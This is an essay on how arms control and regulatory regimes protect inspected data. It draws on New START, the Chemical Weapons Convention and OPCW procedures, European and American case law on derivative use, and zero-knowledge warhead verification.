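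These confidentiality rules all concern release to the public. Like the secrecy rule in the 1987 missile treaty, they did not keep the data from either government's own target planners. Under Article XI, inspections are for confirming declared data and verifying compliance. Like the UN principle of 1988, this governs why a state may inspect but not what it may do with the results.

The main text also does not ban giving the data to another country, although it forbids the parties to transfer the weapons it covers to third parties. If an American official had shown an ally the diagram of a Russian air base, this would not have been a release to the public.

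The two governments may have seen little need to limit how inspection data could be used. Each already aimed nuclear weapons at the other's bases and expected the other to do the same, so neither would have easily believed a promise not to use the data for targeting. Russia had more to fear from the data being passed to others once a third country without nuclear weapons began attacking the same Russian bases.

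### The bomber bases

In December 2022 drones struck Engels, a base for Russian heavy bombers on the Volga, and another air base near Ryazan. Russia blamed Ukraine. Inspections between the United States and Russia had already stopped by then. The two governments had paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia had declared its sites temporarily exempt.

On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He complained that Western governments were demanding to inspect Russian defence sites while helping Ukraine attack Russia's strategic air bases. He said NATO specialists had helped equip the drones used in the attacks. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. The treaty's article on duration allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice but does not provide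 for suspension.

Putin complained that the inspectors Russia admitted would be helping its attacker. No public evidence shows that inspection data guided the drones. The most recent inspection notes were almost three years old when the drones struck. They could still have described fuel stores and buildings, but not where a particular bomber was standing that day. Satellite pictures would have been a better guide. The complaint was still serious, because a host has little reason to admit inspectors from a state that is arming its enemy, however carefully they keep the host's secrets.

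On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks deep inside Russia and hit bombers parked in the open at several bases. Some commentators said New START had forced Russia to leave the aircraft outside so that American satellites could count them. If they were right, the treaty's verification rules would have exposed the bombers even if nobody had misused any data.

Article IV of the treaty required each side to keep its deployed heavy bombers at air bases, but it did not require them to be parked in the open. Article X banned concealment that would stop the other side from checking compliance with its satellites and similar means. However, it made an exception for "environmental shelters" for the weapons covered by the treaty, which included heavy bombers. Russia could therefore have built shelters to keep the weather off its aircraft.

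The exception had limits. The treaty allowed other "cover or concealment practices" at bases for land-based missiles, but did not extend this permission to air bases. Russia would have found it harder to justify nets meant to hide bombers from satellites, and the United States might have disputed whether a bunker built to withstand an attack counted as an environmental shelter. The commentators may also have been thinking of the 1991 START treaty, which let each side ask the other to display the bombers at a chosen base in the open. New START's main text has no such rule.

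The timing also counts against the claim. Russia had suspended its participation more than two years before the attack, and had promised to keep only the numerical limits. It had refused all inspections, so the rule on concealment is unlikely to have kept it from putting up hangars. Russia may not have expected small drones at bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

New START could be extended only once, for up to five years. The Biden administration and Russia extended it in 2021, as City A.M.'s *US informs Russia it will not rejoin Open Skies arms control pact* notes, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspection rights, data exchanges and limits on concealment ended with it. Each government still has the coordinates and site diagrams that the other supplied, and the treaty's article on duration does not settle whether the ban on publishing them still applies.

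## How do chemical inspections protect trade secrets?

New START and Open Skies protected secrets that governments held about their own forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sends OPCW inspectors into privately owned plants, where the secrets belong to companies and may interest competitors more than foreign militaries. Its confidentiality rules are much longer than those of the other two treaties, and they limit how governments may use information from inspections. The rules protect companies mainly by stopping information from leaving the plant, and they offer much less protection once secrets have got out.

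Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, American chemical companies feared losing confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial data whose disclosure would help competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the convention's likely effects on these companies in a 1993 study. A firm may spend years finding the temperature or catalyst that makes a product cheaply, and a trained chemist might work it out from a gauge. Patents often don't help, because patenting a method means publishing it.

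### One inspection, step by step

The process at the ink factory starts with a declaration. Thiodiglycol is on the second of the convention's three lists of chemicals, so a country must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it a year. The company reports its figures to the National Authority, the office that each member state sets up to deal with the OPCW, and the National Authority sends them to The Hague. The minimisation rule in the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* protects the company by letting the OPCW require only the minimum information it needs to do its job.

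The country also chooses how secret its declaration should be. Under the OPCW's handbook for declarations (2008), a diplomat brings a confidential document to headquarters by appointment and hands it over in front of two staff members, who check the diplomat's identity card. The handbook asks governments not to send such documents by email, post, courier or fax.

The next protection is the facility agreement, a contract between the OPCW and the host country about a particular plant. Under the annex, it must specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see, how they take samples and where confidential papers stay. An agreement for the ink factory might give inspectors access to the solvent tanks, the feed pipe and the stock ledger, but not to the laboratory where the company develops new pigments.

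When the inspectors arrive, the plant's staff brief them. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors have to consider the host's proposals for protecting these, including any made partway through the visit.

During the tour, the host can use managed access, which means covering, removing or restricting access to sensitive items. The annex allows the host to take any measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The ink company could tape over the temperature readings on its reactor panel and the customers' names on its drums, but it would have to let the inspectors weigh the drums.

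The convention describes managed access most fully for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. The host may then put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and routine visits have given little evidence of how well these methods work when a host is hiding a weapon as well as a trade secret.

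The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017), which puts the annex into practice, also covers information that inspectors carry away by accident. A laboratory could learn what else the factory makes from dust on a boot or residue in an instrument. The policy lists remedies such as changing clothes, leaving personal belongings outside a sensitive area and cleaning equipment before it leaves. If nothing else works, the inspectors leave the instrument behind.

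A solvent sample that inspectors take from a factory can show whether the factory has a banned chemical, but its impurities may also show how the company makes its product. If the inspectors send a sample to an outside laboratory, the laboratory must first sign a secrecy agreement and later destroy or return the sample. The OPCW normally gives the results its highest level of protection.

The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors must give the host a copy of everything they intend to take away. Under the policy, anything they don't copy to the host counts as irrelevant to the inspection, and they must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. But the host can't veto the findings. If the inspectors still maintain after consultation that a fact bears on compliance, they include it in the report, because otherwise a host could hide a weapons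 programme by calling it a trade secret.

After the inspection, plans and photographs that inspectors need only for this plant can stay there, locked up. For material that goes to The Hague, staff replace the plant's name with a code where possible and record who reads each item and when. The ink factory's customer list and process diagrams would probably never leave the site, which protects them better than a secrecy agreement would.

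### Damage and advantage

Information is classified by how much damage its disclosure could do to a country, a company, a person or the OPCW itself, and by how much "particular or selective advantage" it could give someone else. The second criterion suits trade secrets, because a leaked pigment formula might do no noticeable harm to a country but be very valuable to one foreign firm.

Depending on the answers, the material becomes Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. General reports on verification might be Restricted, while unpublished details of a production process might be Protected. Highly Protected material can include process diagrams, site photographs and lists of customers and the quantities they bought. If an inspector sees something sensitive that nobody has labelled, she has to treat it as Highly Protected until the host decides otherwise. Melono (2024) announced a further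 label, OPCW Official, for all the organisation's unclassified material in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*.

These labels determine how people must handle a document, but not who may read it. The annex entitles every member government to the others' declarations, whatever their label. The government of the ink company's foreign competitor may therefore be able to read the company's declared figures. Members have to accept this commercial risk because they need the figures to judge each other's compliance.

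### The limit on governments

Article VII of the convention requires member states to treat information they receive in confidence from the OPCW "exclusively in connection with" their rights and obligations under the convention. This use limit resembles the one in Open Skies, and it covers derivative use. A trade ministry that read a declaration and then advised a local firm to undercut the ink company would be breaking it, even if the ministry never showed anyone the document. Members can still use the information for enforcement, because questioning each other's compliance is one of their rights under the convention.

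OPCW staff have a similar duty under their secrecy agreements, which forbid them to use or disclose confidential information without permission, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The annex requires these agreements to last for five years after an employee leaves. Its own ban on disclosure by former staff has no end date, so an inspector who joins a chemical company six years after leaving is still forbidden to tell the company what she saw.

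Governments are harder to supervise than employees. If the Director-General asks, a member must explain how it handles the OPCW's confidential information and name the people who have received it. But the policy doesn't require regular checks, and a list of names can't show what those people did with the information. Open Skies gave its members no comparable way to track a photograph after another state had obtained a copy.

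In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, used a confidential laboratory report for a political purpose. Britain had blamed Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent. Lavrov read aloud from the report, written for the OPCW's investigation, which mentioned traces of a different chemical, BZ. He suggested that BZ had poisoned them. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratories' work. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), an article on the website al-bab, recounts the episode but doesn't explain how Lavrov got the report. The day before he spoke, four Russian intelligence agents had been caught trying to hack the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters.

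If the OPCW gave Russia the report in confidence, reading it out was hard to reconcile with Article VII. If Russia stole it, the article does not clearly apply, because it covers only information that a state "receives in confidence". A company faces the same gap when a foreign intelligence service steals its inspection file.

### What happens after a leak

The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach or if there are enough signs of one. The policy gives companies no right to require an investigation, so the ink company would normally have to persuade its government to complain. Investigators weigh how much of a competitive advantage someone gained, whether the breach was deliberate, and how much harm it did.

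The remedies closely follow the 1991 draft. Staff can be disciplined and, in serious cases, lose their immunity, but the OPCW itself is not liable. The Director-General can also censure former staff, bar them from working for the OPCW again or take away benefits such as their savings in its provident fund. The policy leaves compensation to national law.

Disputes can go to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people appointed by the member states but serving in a personal capacity. According to the OPCW's description, the commission can hear disputes over breaches involving both a member state and the organisation, disputes referred by the annual conference of member states, and disputes that two member states agree to bring. Companies can't bring a case themselves.

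The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can impose a binding decision only if the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to arbitration. It therefore cannot make the OPCW pay a company, or make an unwilling government stop using what it has learned.

The commission has probably never decided a real case. By May 2016 nobody had asked it to resolve a dispute (OPCW, 2016). In May 2024 its members were still practising on invented cases, this time with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which serves as the commission's registry. Melono, then deputy head of the OPCW, told them that they were well equipped to do their job "if called upon".

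That could mean there have been no serious commercial leaks, and no proven case of an inspector passing a company's secrets to a competitor has become public. But a firm that obtained a rival's process would have good reason to keep quiet, and the rival might blame its lost sales on ordinary competition. A government might also prefer to complain privately, since the commission can only make a recommendation.

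### The Douma leak

The OPCW's best-known breach exposed an internal assessment of a chemical attack rather than trade secrets. The attack killed more than 40 people in April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, a British-based group that disputed such attacks published the assessment, written by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. He thought someone had more likely placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than dropped them from the air. Reuters reported that the leak fuelled a Russian-backed theory that the attack was staged.

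The OPCW's investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. They found that Henderson, whom their report calls Inspector A, had recruited university professors to help him after his superior told him not to contact outsiders. Henderson gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained Highly Protected documents and images. The investigators also found that a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, kept discussing Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left in August 2018, and that some of those staff had no need to know it.

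The investigators concluded that both men had broken the confidentiality rules, but they did not have enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website. Henderson refused to name the colleagues he had shown it to, and the OPCW could not force him to. A leaked formula that a rival company used in private would be even harder to trace than this document, which was public and had a known author.

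The inquiry's structure was also awkward, because the Director-General was responsible for investigating and punishing two critics of the Douma report that his own organisation was defending. He appointed outside investigators but put his own deputy in charge. Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against him and pay damages. Al-bab's article, which is hostile to him, reports that he was awarded €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought, and stresses that the tribunal ruled on the OPCW's disciplinary procedure, not on what happened in Douma.

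Whelan's supporters call him a whistleblower, while the Director-General said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Whoever is right, a strict secrecy rule can stop an inspector from exposing a flawed finding as well as from selling a trade secret. The annex has no separate provision for whistleblowers.

### The American law of 1998

The United States addressed some of industry's fears in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records, so a competitor might otherwise have tried to request a company's declaration. The 1998 act exempts confidential business information that the government acquires under the convention. Officials who knowingly disclose this information to someone not entitled to it face up to five years in prison.

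The exemption makes information confidential, but with broad exceptions. The government may still give the information to the OPCW and to congressional committees, and may share it with other federal agencies to enforce other laws. For example, if inspectors at an American ink factory found illegally buried waste, the act would not necessarily keep their finding from the officials who prosecute polluters. The government may also disclose information when it decides that the national interest requires it.

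The act's provisions on compensation go further than the convention's. The OPCW accepts no liability for losses its inspectors cause, but a company can sue the United States for them. Once the company has made a plausible case that an inspection exposed its secrets, the government has to disprove it. This helps because a company can rarely show exactly how a competitor learned its methods.

The act also provides for sanctions on foreign firms that profit from leaked information. These sanctions would directly discourage derivative use because they threaten the firm that gains from a secret as well as the inspector who leaked it. However, they still depend on someone discovering that the firm has the information and persuading the US government to act.

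Two other provisions protect secrets but weaken verification. Inspectors may not send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad, although the convention allows analysis at approved laboratories outside the inspected country. This rule benefits American companies, but if every member copied it, inspectors would have to rely on laboratories inside the country they suspected. The president may also refuse an inspection that he believes could threaten national security. If other members adopted the same rule, any government could keep inspectors out of the sites that most worried its neighbours.

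### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and factories, but the negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without giving much assurance that countries were complying.

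The drug companies' fears for their trade secrets were reasonable, because they had more to lose from a sample than a chemical company does. Anyone who obtains a few cells of a valuable strain from a fermenter can grow more of it, while a drum of solvent offers at most clues to a manufacturing process.

Concern for trade secrets is unlikely to explain the failure by itself, because the draft protocol also allowed managed access, and the American chemical industry had accepted inspections on similar terms. Some critics of the American decision thought the government was mainly protecting its own biodefence research. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a small germ factory from equipment available on the open market. Inspectors might have asked why a country that had renounced germ weapons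 was running such projects.

American officials also argued that inspections would not catch cheats. A laboratory can grow a dangerous germ in ordinary equipment, destroy it before inspectors arrive and start again from a tiny stored sample. If this is right, visits would have exposed companies' secrets for little benefit. Other observers blamed the Bush administration's general dislike of multilateral treaties. Some developing countries were also unhappy with the draft because it left Western export controls in place.

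Doubts about detection probably mattered more than concerns about trade secrets. Better confidentiality rules might have satisfied the drug companies, but they could not have made a hidden biological weapons programme easier to find. The draft's many safeguards for host countries may have strengthened the doubts about detection, since each one gave a cheating country another way to hide evidence from inspectors.

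## Can the law stop officials using what they have learned?

An official who has read a factory's customer list cannot unlearn it, and arms control treaties mostly rely on her not to act on it. Domestic and European courts have more experience with this problem than the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, which has not decided a real case. Judges have ruled on what competition officials may do when they search an office for evidence of one cartel and find signs of another, and on how prosecutors may use what they know when they try people whom Congress has already forced to testify.

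### "Acute amnesia"

In October 1983 the European Commission inspected several companies that it suspected of running a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. Its officials found information suggesting similar deals involving two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene. In January 1987, partly because of this information, the Commission ordered an inspection of Dow Chemical's Dutch subsidiary. Dow objected that European competition law allowed the Commission to use information only for the investigation that had produced it.

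In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the European Court of Justice accepted half of this argument but ruled against Dow. It held that the Commission could not use papers from an inspection as evidence of an offence that the inspection had not been about, because a company has to know what inspectors are looking for before it can judge how far it must cooperate and how to defend itself. But the Commission could open a new inquiry if inspectors happened to find signs of another offence. The judges thought that banning such inquiries would hinder enforcement more than fairness to companies required.

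The ruling forbids direct use but permits derivative use. The Commission has to name its new suspicion and collect its evidence again, so the company gets notice but can still be fined. In a later appeal by the PVC producers, whose case had also grown out of the 1983 inspections, the European Court of Justice let the Commission ask for the same documents a second time. Otherwise, a company under inspection could have protected itself by handing over proof of its other violations.

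The court also had to consider onward transfer, because the Commission sent national authorities copies of much of what companies told it. Spain's competition authority had accused seven banks and their trade association of colluding over services and charges. The banks said the case relied on answers and forms they had given the Commission. The Spanish government replied that Spanish and European competition law had the same aims, so it could use the information to enforce either.

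The European court disagreed in *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española* (1992), the Spanish Banks case. It ruled that national authorities could not use the papers as evidence. It held that professional secrecy also bars an authority that lawfully holds information from using it for another purpose, unless a law expressly allows this. That is broader than confidentiality in most arms control treaties. The 1987 missile treaty, for example, only barred inspectors from telling others what they had learned.

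However, they did not require national officials to forget what they had read, which the court called "acute amnesia", a phrase it borrowed from the Commission and the Spanish tribunal. Officials could take the information into account when deciding whether to open a case, provided they kept it confidential and proved the facts with evidence gathered under national law.

Nobody had to show that the Spanish investigators would have found this evidence without the Commission's papers. Knowing which bank and which charge to look at gives an investigator a large advantage. The same exception in an arms control treaty would leave the host with little protection, because a military planner can choose a bombing target from a lead alone, without having to prove anything to a judge.

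The exception is also risky when the state owns a business. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had a contract for Norwegian gas that it did not want the Commission to pass to Dutch officials, because the Dutch state part-owned SEP's other gas supplier. An official who helps to run the state's gas company can hardly ignore a competitor's price once he knows it. In *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the court accepted that secrecy rules might not be enough to prevent this. Before passing on the contract, the Commission had to rule on SEP's objection and give it time to go to court.

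Under Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, the current EU law, the Commission may still use information it collects in an inspection only for the purpose for which the information was acquired. But Article 12 now lets the Commission and national authorities exchange evidence and use it to enforce EU competition rules, provided the case concerns the subject for which the sender collected it. The Spanish Banks judgment had left room for this kind of express permission.

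The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on large online platforms, also lists permitted second uses, so a company can see in advance who else may use its answers. Under Article 36, reproduced in Prighter's *Professional secrecy*, officials may use what a platform reports about planned takeovers in merger control, and what it reports about profiling its users to enforce data protection law.

### Proof of an independent source

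American criminal law restricts derivative use much more tightly. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give answers that could incriminate them. The government can compel them to answer only if it grants them immunity.

Congress took a century to settle how much immunity witnesses needed. An 1868 law protected only the testimony itself, so prosecutors could still use it to search for other evidence. The Supreme Court found this inadequate in 1892, and the following year Congress banned any prosecution over the matters a witness had testified about. Since 1970 prosecutors have been able to bring such charges again, but they may not use the testimony or anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it.

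The Supreme Court upheld the 1970 law in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The witnesses had objected that prosecutors would pick up names and leads in ways too subtle for cross-examination to uncover. The court responded by putting the burden of proof on the prosecution. Once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity about matters related to the charges, the prosecution must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

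Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought this protection was too weak. Only the government knows how it obtained its evidence, he argued, and information passes through so many people in an investigating bureaucracy that even an honest prosecutor cannot be sure none of them used the testimony.

The prosecution of Oliver North showed how heavy the burden could be. In July 1987 North, a Marine officer who had worked on the White House's national security staff, testified to Congress for six days about secret arms sales to Iran and how money from the sales had gone to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress had compelled him to testify by granting him immunity, and television carried the hearings live.

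Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating North, had foreseen the problem. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* describes how his staff recorded witnesses' statements before North testified, which lawyers call "canning". Walsh also shielded prosecutors and investigators from the testimony. The same office's *United States v. Oliver L. North* reports that the trial judge excused every potential juror who remembered any of it and warned witnesses to speak only from personal knowledge. In May 1989 the jury convicted North on three counts.

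The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the convictions aside in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). It accepted that Walsh had kept his own staff from significant exposure to North's testimony, but many witnesses were "thoroughly soaked" in it. Officials at the Justice Department and the CIA had watched it and studied transcripts to prepare themselves or their superiors to testify. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser who had already appeared before Congress, asked to return after North testified and then changed his account.

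The appeals court held that refreshing a witness's memory with North's compelled testimony was itself a use of that testimony, rejecting the trial judge's view that it did no harm if the witness told the truth. It gave the example of a witness who has forgotten an event, listens from the gallery to the defendant's compelled account, and can then describe the event in court. The court ordered a new hearing to establish, witness by witness and if necessary "line-by-line", what each had drawn from North's testimony. It softened the order somewhat when Walsh asked it to reconsider, but he still thought it too burdensome and dropped the case.

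Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented, found it striking that North's lawyers could not point to a single instance of tainted testimony. If North had had to prove the taint, he would probably have lost. The ruling therefore protected him even though nobody had shown misuse, and it let a man whom a jury had found guilty go free.

Such a strict rule is open to manipulation. North was later a witness at the trial of his former superior, John Poindexter, who had also testified to Congress under immunity. North said he could no longer separate his own experience from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The trial judge, who thought North was lying to help Poindexter, let him testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit reversed all five convictions because the prosecution had not met its burden. Chief Judge Abner Mikva complained in a partial dissent that future defendants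 would need only "a well timed case of amnesia".

Courts also disagree about uses that never produce evidence, such as deciding whether to prosecute or planning a cross-examination. One appeals court ruled against a prosecutor who had read three volumes of a man's testimony without knowing it was immunized, because he could not have put it out of his mind. Other courts feared that this approach would block a prosecution whenever a prosecutor had seen the testimony. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in North's case. Uses of this kind would matter most in an arms control dispute, because a general or a trade negotiator can act on inspection information without presenting any of it as evidence.

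Prosecutors can sometimes meet the burden. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American security company, shot civilians in a Baghdad square and then gave compelled statements to State Department investigators. The statements leaked to the press, and witnesses read them. The trial judge dismissed the charges after finding that the statements had tainted a guard's journal, some physical evidence, and the testimony of other guards and Iraqi witnesses. The D.C. Circuit (2011) sent the case back and told him to separate the tainted evidence from the rest instead of rejecting all of it. A jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

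### Compensation for safety data

Excluding evidence does not help a company whose secrets have benefited a competitor, because the competitor does not need to go to court to profit from them. American pesticide law, for example, provides for compensation instead. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must give the Environmental Protection Agency studies of its effects on health and the environment. Under amendments Congress passed in 1978, the agency could rely on one company's studies when considering another's application. The second company might never see the data, but it no longer had to pay for similar studies. In many cases the second company had to compensate the first, and an arbitrator would set the amount if they disagreed.

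Monsanto sued, having spent more than $23.6 million on its studies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The owner could lose this property even if the data never leaked, because letting others benefit from the data could destroy its value as a secret. The case therefore covers an agency's derivative use of the data as well as disclosure.

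Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what it had promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would not disclose a company's trade secrets or use them for a competitor without permission. Monsanto was entitled to rely on this guarantee, so breaking it could amount to taking the company's property. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before 1972, when there was no guarantee, or after the 1978 amendments, when it knew the new terms.

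Under this remedy, Monsanto could claim money if the arbitration scheme paid too little, but it could not stop the agency from using the data. Congress could also remove the protection from future submissions just by announcing the change in advance. The court treated submission as a voluntary exchange for the right to sell pesticides, but a pesticide maker that refused would have had to give up the American market.

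### Immunity for people who report

A government that depends on voluntary reports has a practical reason to limit how it uses them. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain, but other airlines had not been warned. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

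NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. An FAA regulation also forbids the agency to use the reports, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots have another reason to report, because the FAA will normally waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation it learns of from another source if the pilot reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record.

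NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who sent one. This record suggests that pilots trust the system, but it does not show how many crashes the system has prevented. The system depends less on proving misuse than the rule in *Kastigar* does, because the people who could punish a pilot normally never learn that he sent a report.

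The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers similar protection to companies that tell the US government about attempted hacking. Agencies may use the technical details to defend computer systems, respond to threats of death or serious harm, and prosecute certain crimes, such as fraud and espionage. They may not use these details to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities, but may draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, a form of minimisation.

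The act was due to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026. The act provides that its protections continue to cover information companies shared while it was in force, whereas the Open Skies Treaty left unclear what happened to pictures after a member withdrew. A lapse therefore leaves only later reports unprotected, but companies that expect one have a reason to stop reporting.

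### The census in wartime

The US Census Bureau had promised people that it would use their answers only for statistics. In March 1942, less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended that protection. The Second War Powers Act let the secretary of commerce, who oversaw the bureau, give census information to any federal agency for use in the war, regardless of other laws.

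In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported evidence from government records that the bureau had used this power. In August 1943 the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied a list of 79 people within about a week. The transfer is well documented, but it was legal at the time because Congress had already changed the law.

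The bureau had also helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast by giving it population counts for small areas, in some places down to city blocks. These counts named no one, so they did not break the confidentiality rule, which protected individuals' answers. A use limit that allowed only peaceful statistical purposes would have forbidden the bureau from supplying them for the removals. Seltzer and Anderson found no proof that the bureau also gave the army names for this purpose.

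The wartime suspension of census confidentiality ended in 1947. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a federal regulator demand copies of census forms that a company had kept in its own files. Congress protected such copies the following year. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, did not override census confidentiality. A general security law therefore need not override a specific promise of confidentiality, but Congress could still explicitly withdraw the promise.

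### What makes a legal limit hold

The burden of proof matters most when misuse leaves little trace. North did not have to show which witness had relied on his testimony. The American chemical weapons act of 1998 also shifts the burden when a company says an inspection exposed its secrets. But a company in Dow's position cannot object even if it can show exactly where the Commission got its lead. In Iraq, Ritter would have needed the Pentagon's targeting files to prove the Pentagon had used his teams' findings.

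Shifting the burden is fair only if the accused has some way to meet it. Walsh had statements dated before North's testimony and records of how he had shielded his staff from it. If military planners had kept similar records of what they knew before each inspection, and had never sat in on debriefings, they could have shown that the barracks in Tikrit was already on their list. But Walsh had to open his files to a judge, whereas no treaty body could have compelled the Pentagon to open its files.

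Separating staff works best when an agency sets it up before the information arrives. NASA can keep a pilot's name from the FAA because it receives the report first. Walsh isolated his own office, but he could not isolate the Justice Department and CIA officials who became his witnesses. Inspectors from an intelligence agency would be even harder to separate from that agency because they normally return to their old jobs.

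Excluding tainted evidence deters prosecutors because they need a conviction. It would not deter a government that wanted to bomb a site or win a trade dispute. Compensation is more useful for commercial secrets, if someone can put a price on the loss. It would have helped the 79 people on the Treasury's list much less, because their main interest was in keeping their names and addresses from the Secret Service.

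Protection against repeal is the hardest part to write into an ordinary statute. The rule in *Kastigar* comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot suspend it by passing another law. Census confidentiality had no constitutional backing in 1942, and the Census Bureau could answer the Treasury so quickly because it still had the names. A legislature can still limit the damage from a repeal in a later emergency by having agencies collect less and destroy identifying details when they no longer need them.

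## Can an inspector get an answer without the underlying data?

Courts struggle to stop officials from using what they know, and treaty bodies have less power than courts. Another approach is to let inspectors learn only whether the inspected party is complying. Physicists worked out how to do this for nuclear warheads, so that a country can prove it is dismantling real weapons without revealing how they work. Computer scientists have developed similar methods for AI, and in 2026 outside evaluators used one of them to test a commercial Google model.

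### The sealed box

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty had a neutron detector that could tell one type of missile from another, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Confirming that a container holds a genuine warhead takes a more revealing measurement. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detailed record of them can show the type of plutonium, roughly how much there is and what surrounds it, all of which are secrets of bomb design.

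An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. For a warhead, it could be a sealed case containing a detector and a small computer. The computer checks the gamma-ray measurements against criteria both sides have accepted, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, then lights a green or red lamp and erases the data.

Both sides have to trust the case. The host fears that the inspectors have hidden a memory chip in it, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green for an empty barrel. Either side could take the case apart beforehand, but the last one to handle it could still tamper with it. After the case has measured a warhead, the host will not let the inspectors open it, because some of the data might still be inside. The two sides could build 20 identical cases and let the inspectors pick some to dismantle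 and one to use. That would expose crude tampering, but perhaps not tampering built into the chips.

### A detector that never holds the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way for an inspector to get an answer without the underlying data in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version compares the item the host wants to dismantle with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

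A beam of neutrons passes through the item to a grid of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a picture, like an X-ray. To hide the picture, the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with counts that form the opposite pattern.

Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 counts at one position. The host preloads that detector with 700, and the inspector sees about 1,000. At another position the warhead adds 450, so the host preloads 550, and the inspector again sees about 1,000. A genuine warhead therefore gives about the same total at every position. An item that adds only 200 at the first position gives a total of about 900 there.

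Neutrons arrive at random, so the readings vary. A count that averages 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000, so 900 is about three standard deviations too low. If the inspector set the threshold at 950, a genuine warhead would fail at this one detector about 6% of the time, and the false item would pass about 5% of the time. A measurement ten times longer, with preloads ten times larger, would give about 10,000 for the real warhead and 9,000 for the false one. The standard deviation would be about 100, so the inspector would almost never confuse the two.

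The preload has to be random too. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and the standard deviation would be about 17 instead of 32. After enough measurements, an inspector could work out the secret 300 from the spread. The host therefore loads a number that varies around 700 the way neutron counts do, so the total varies like any other count averaging 1,000.

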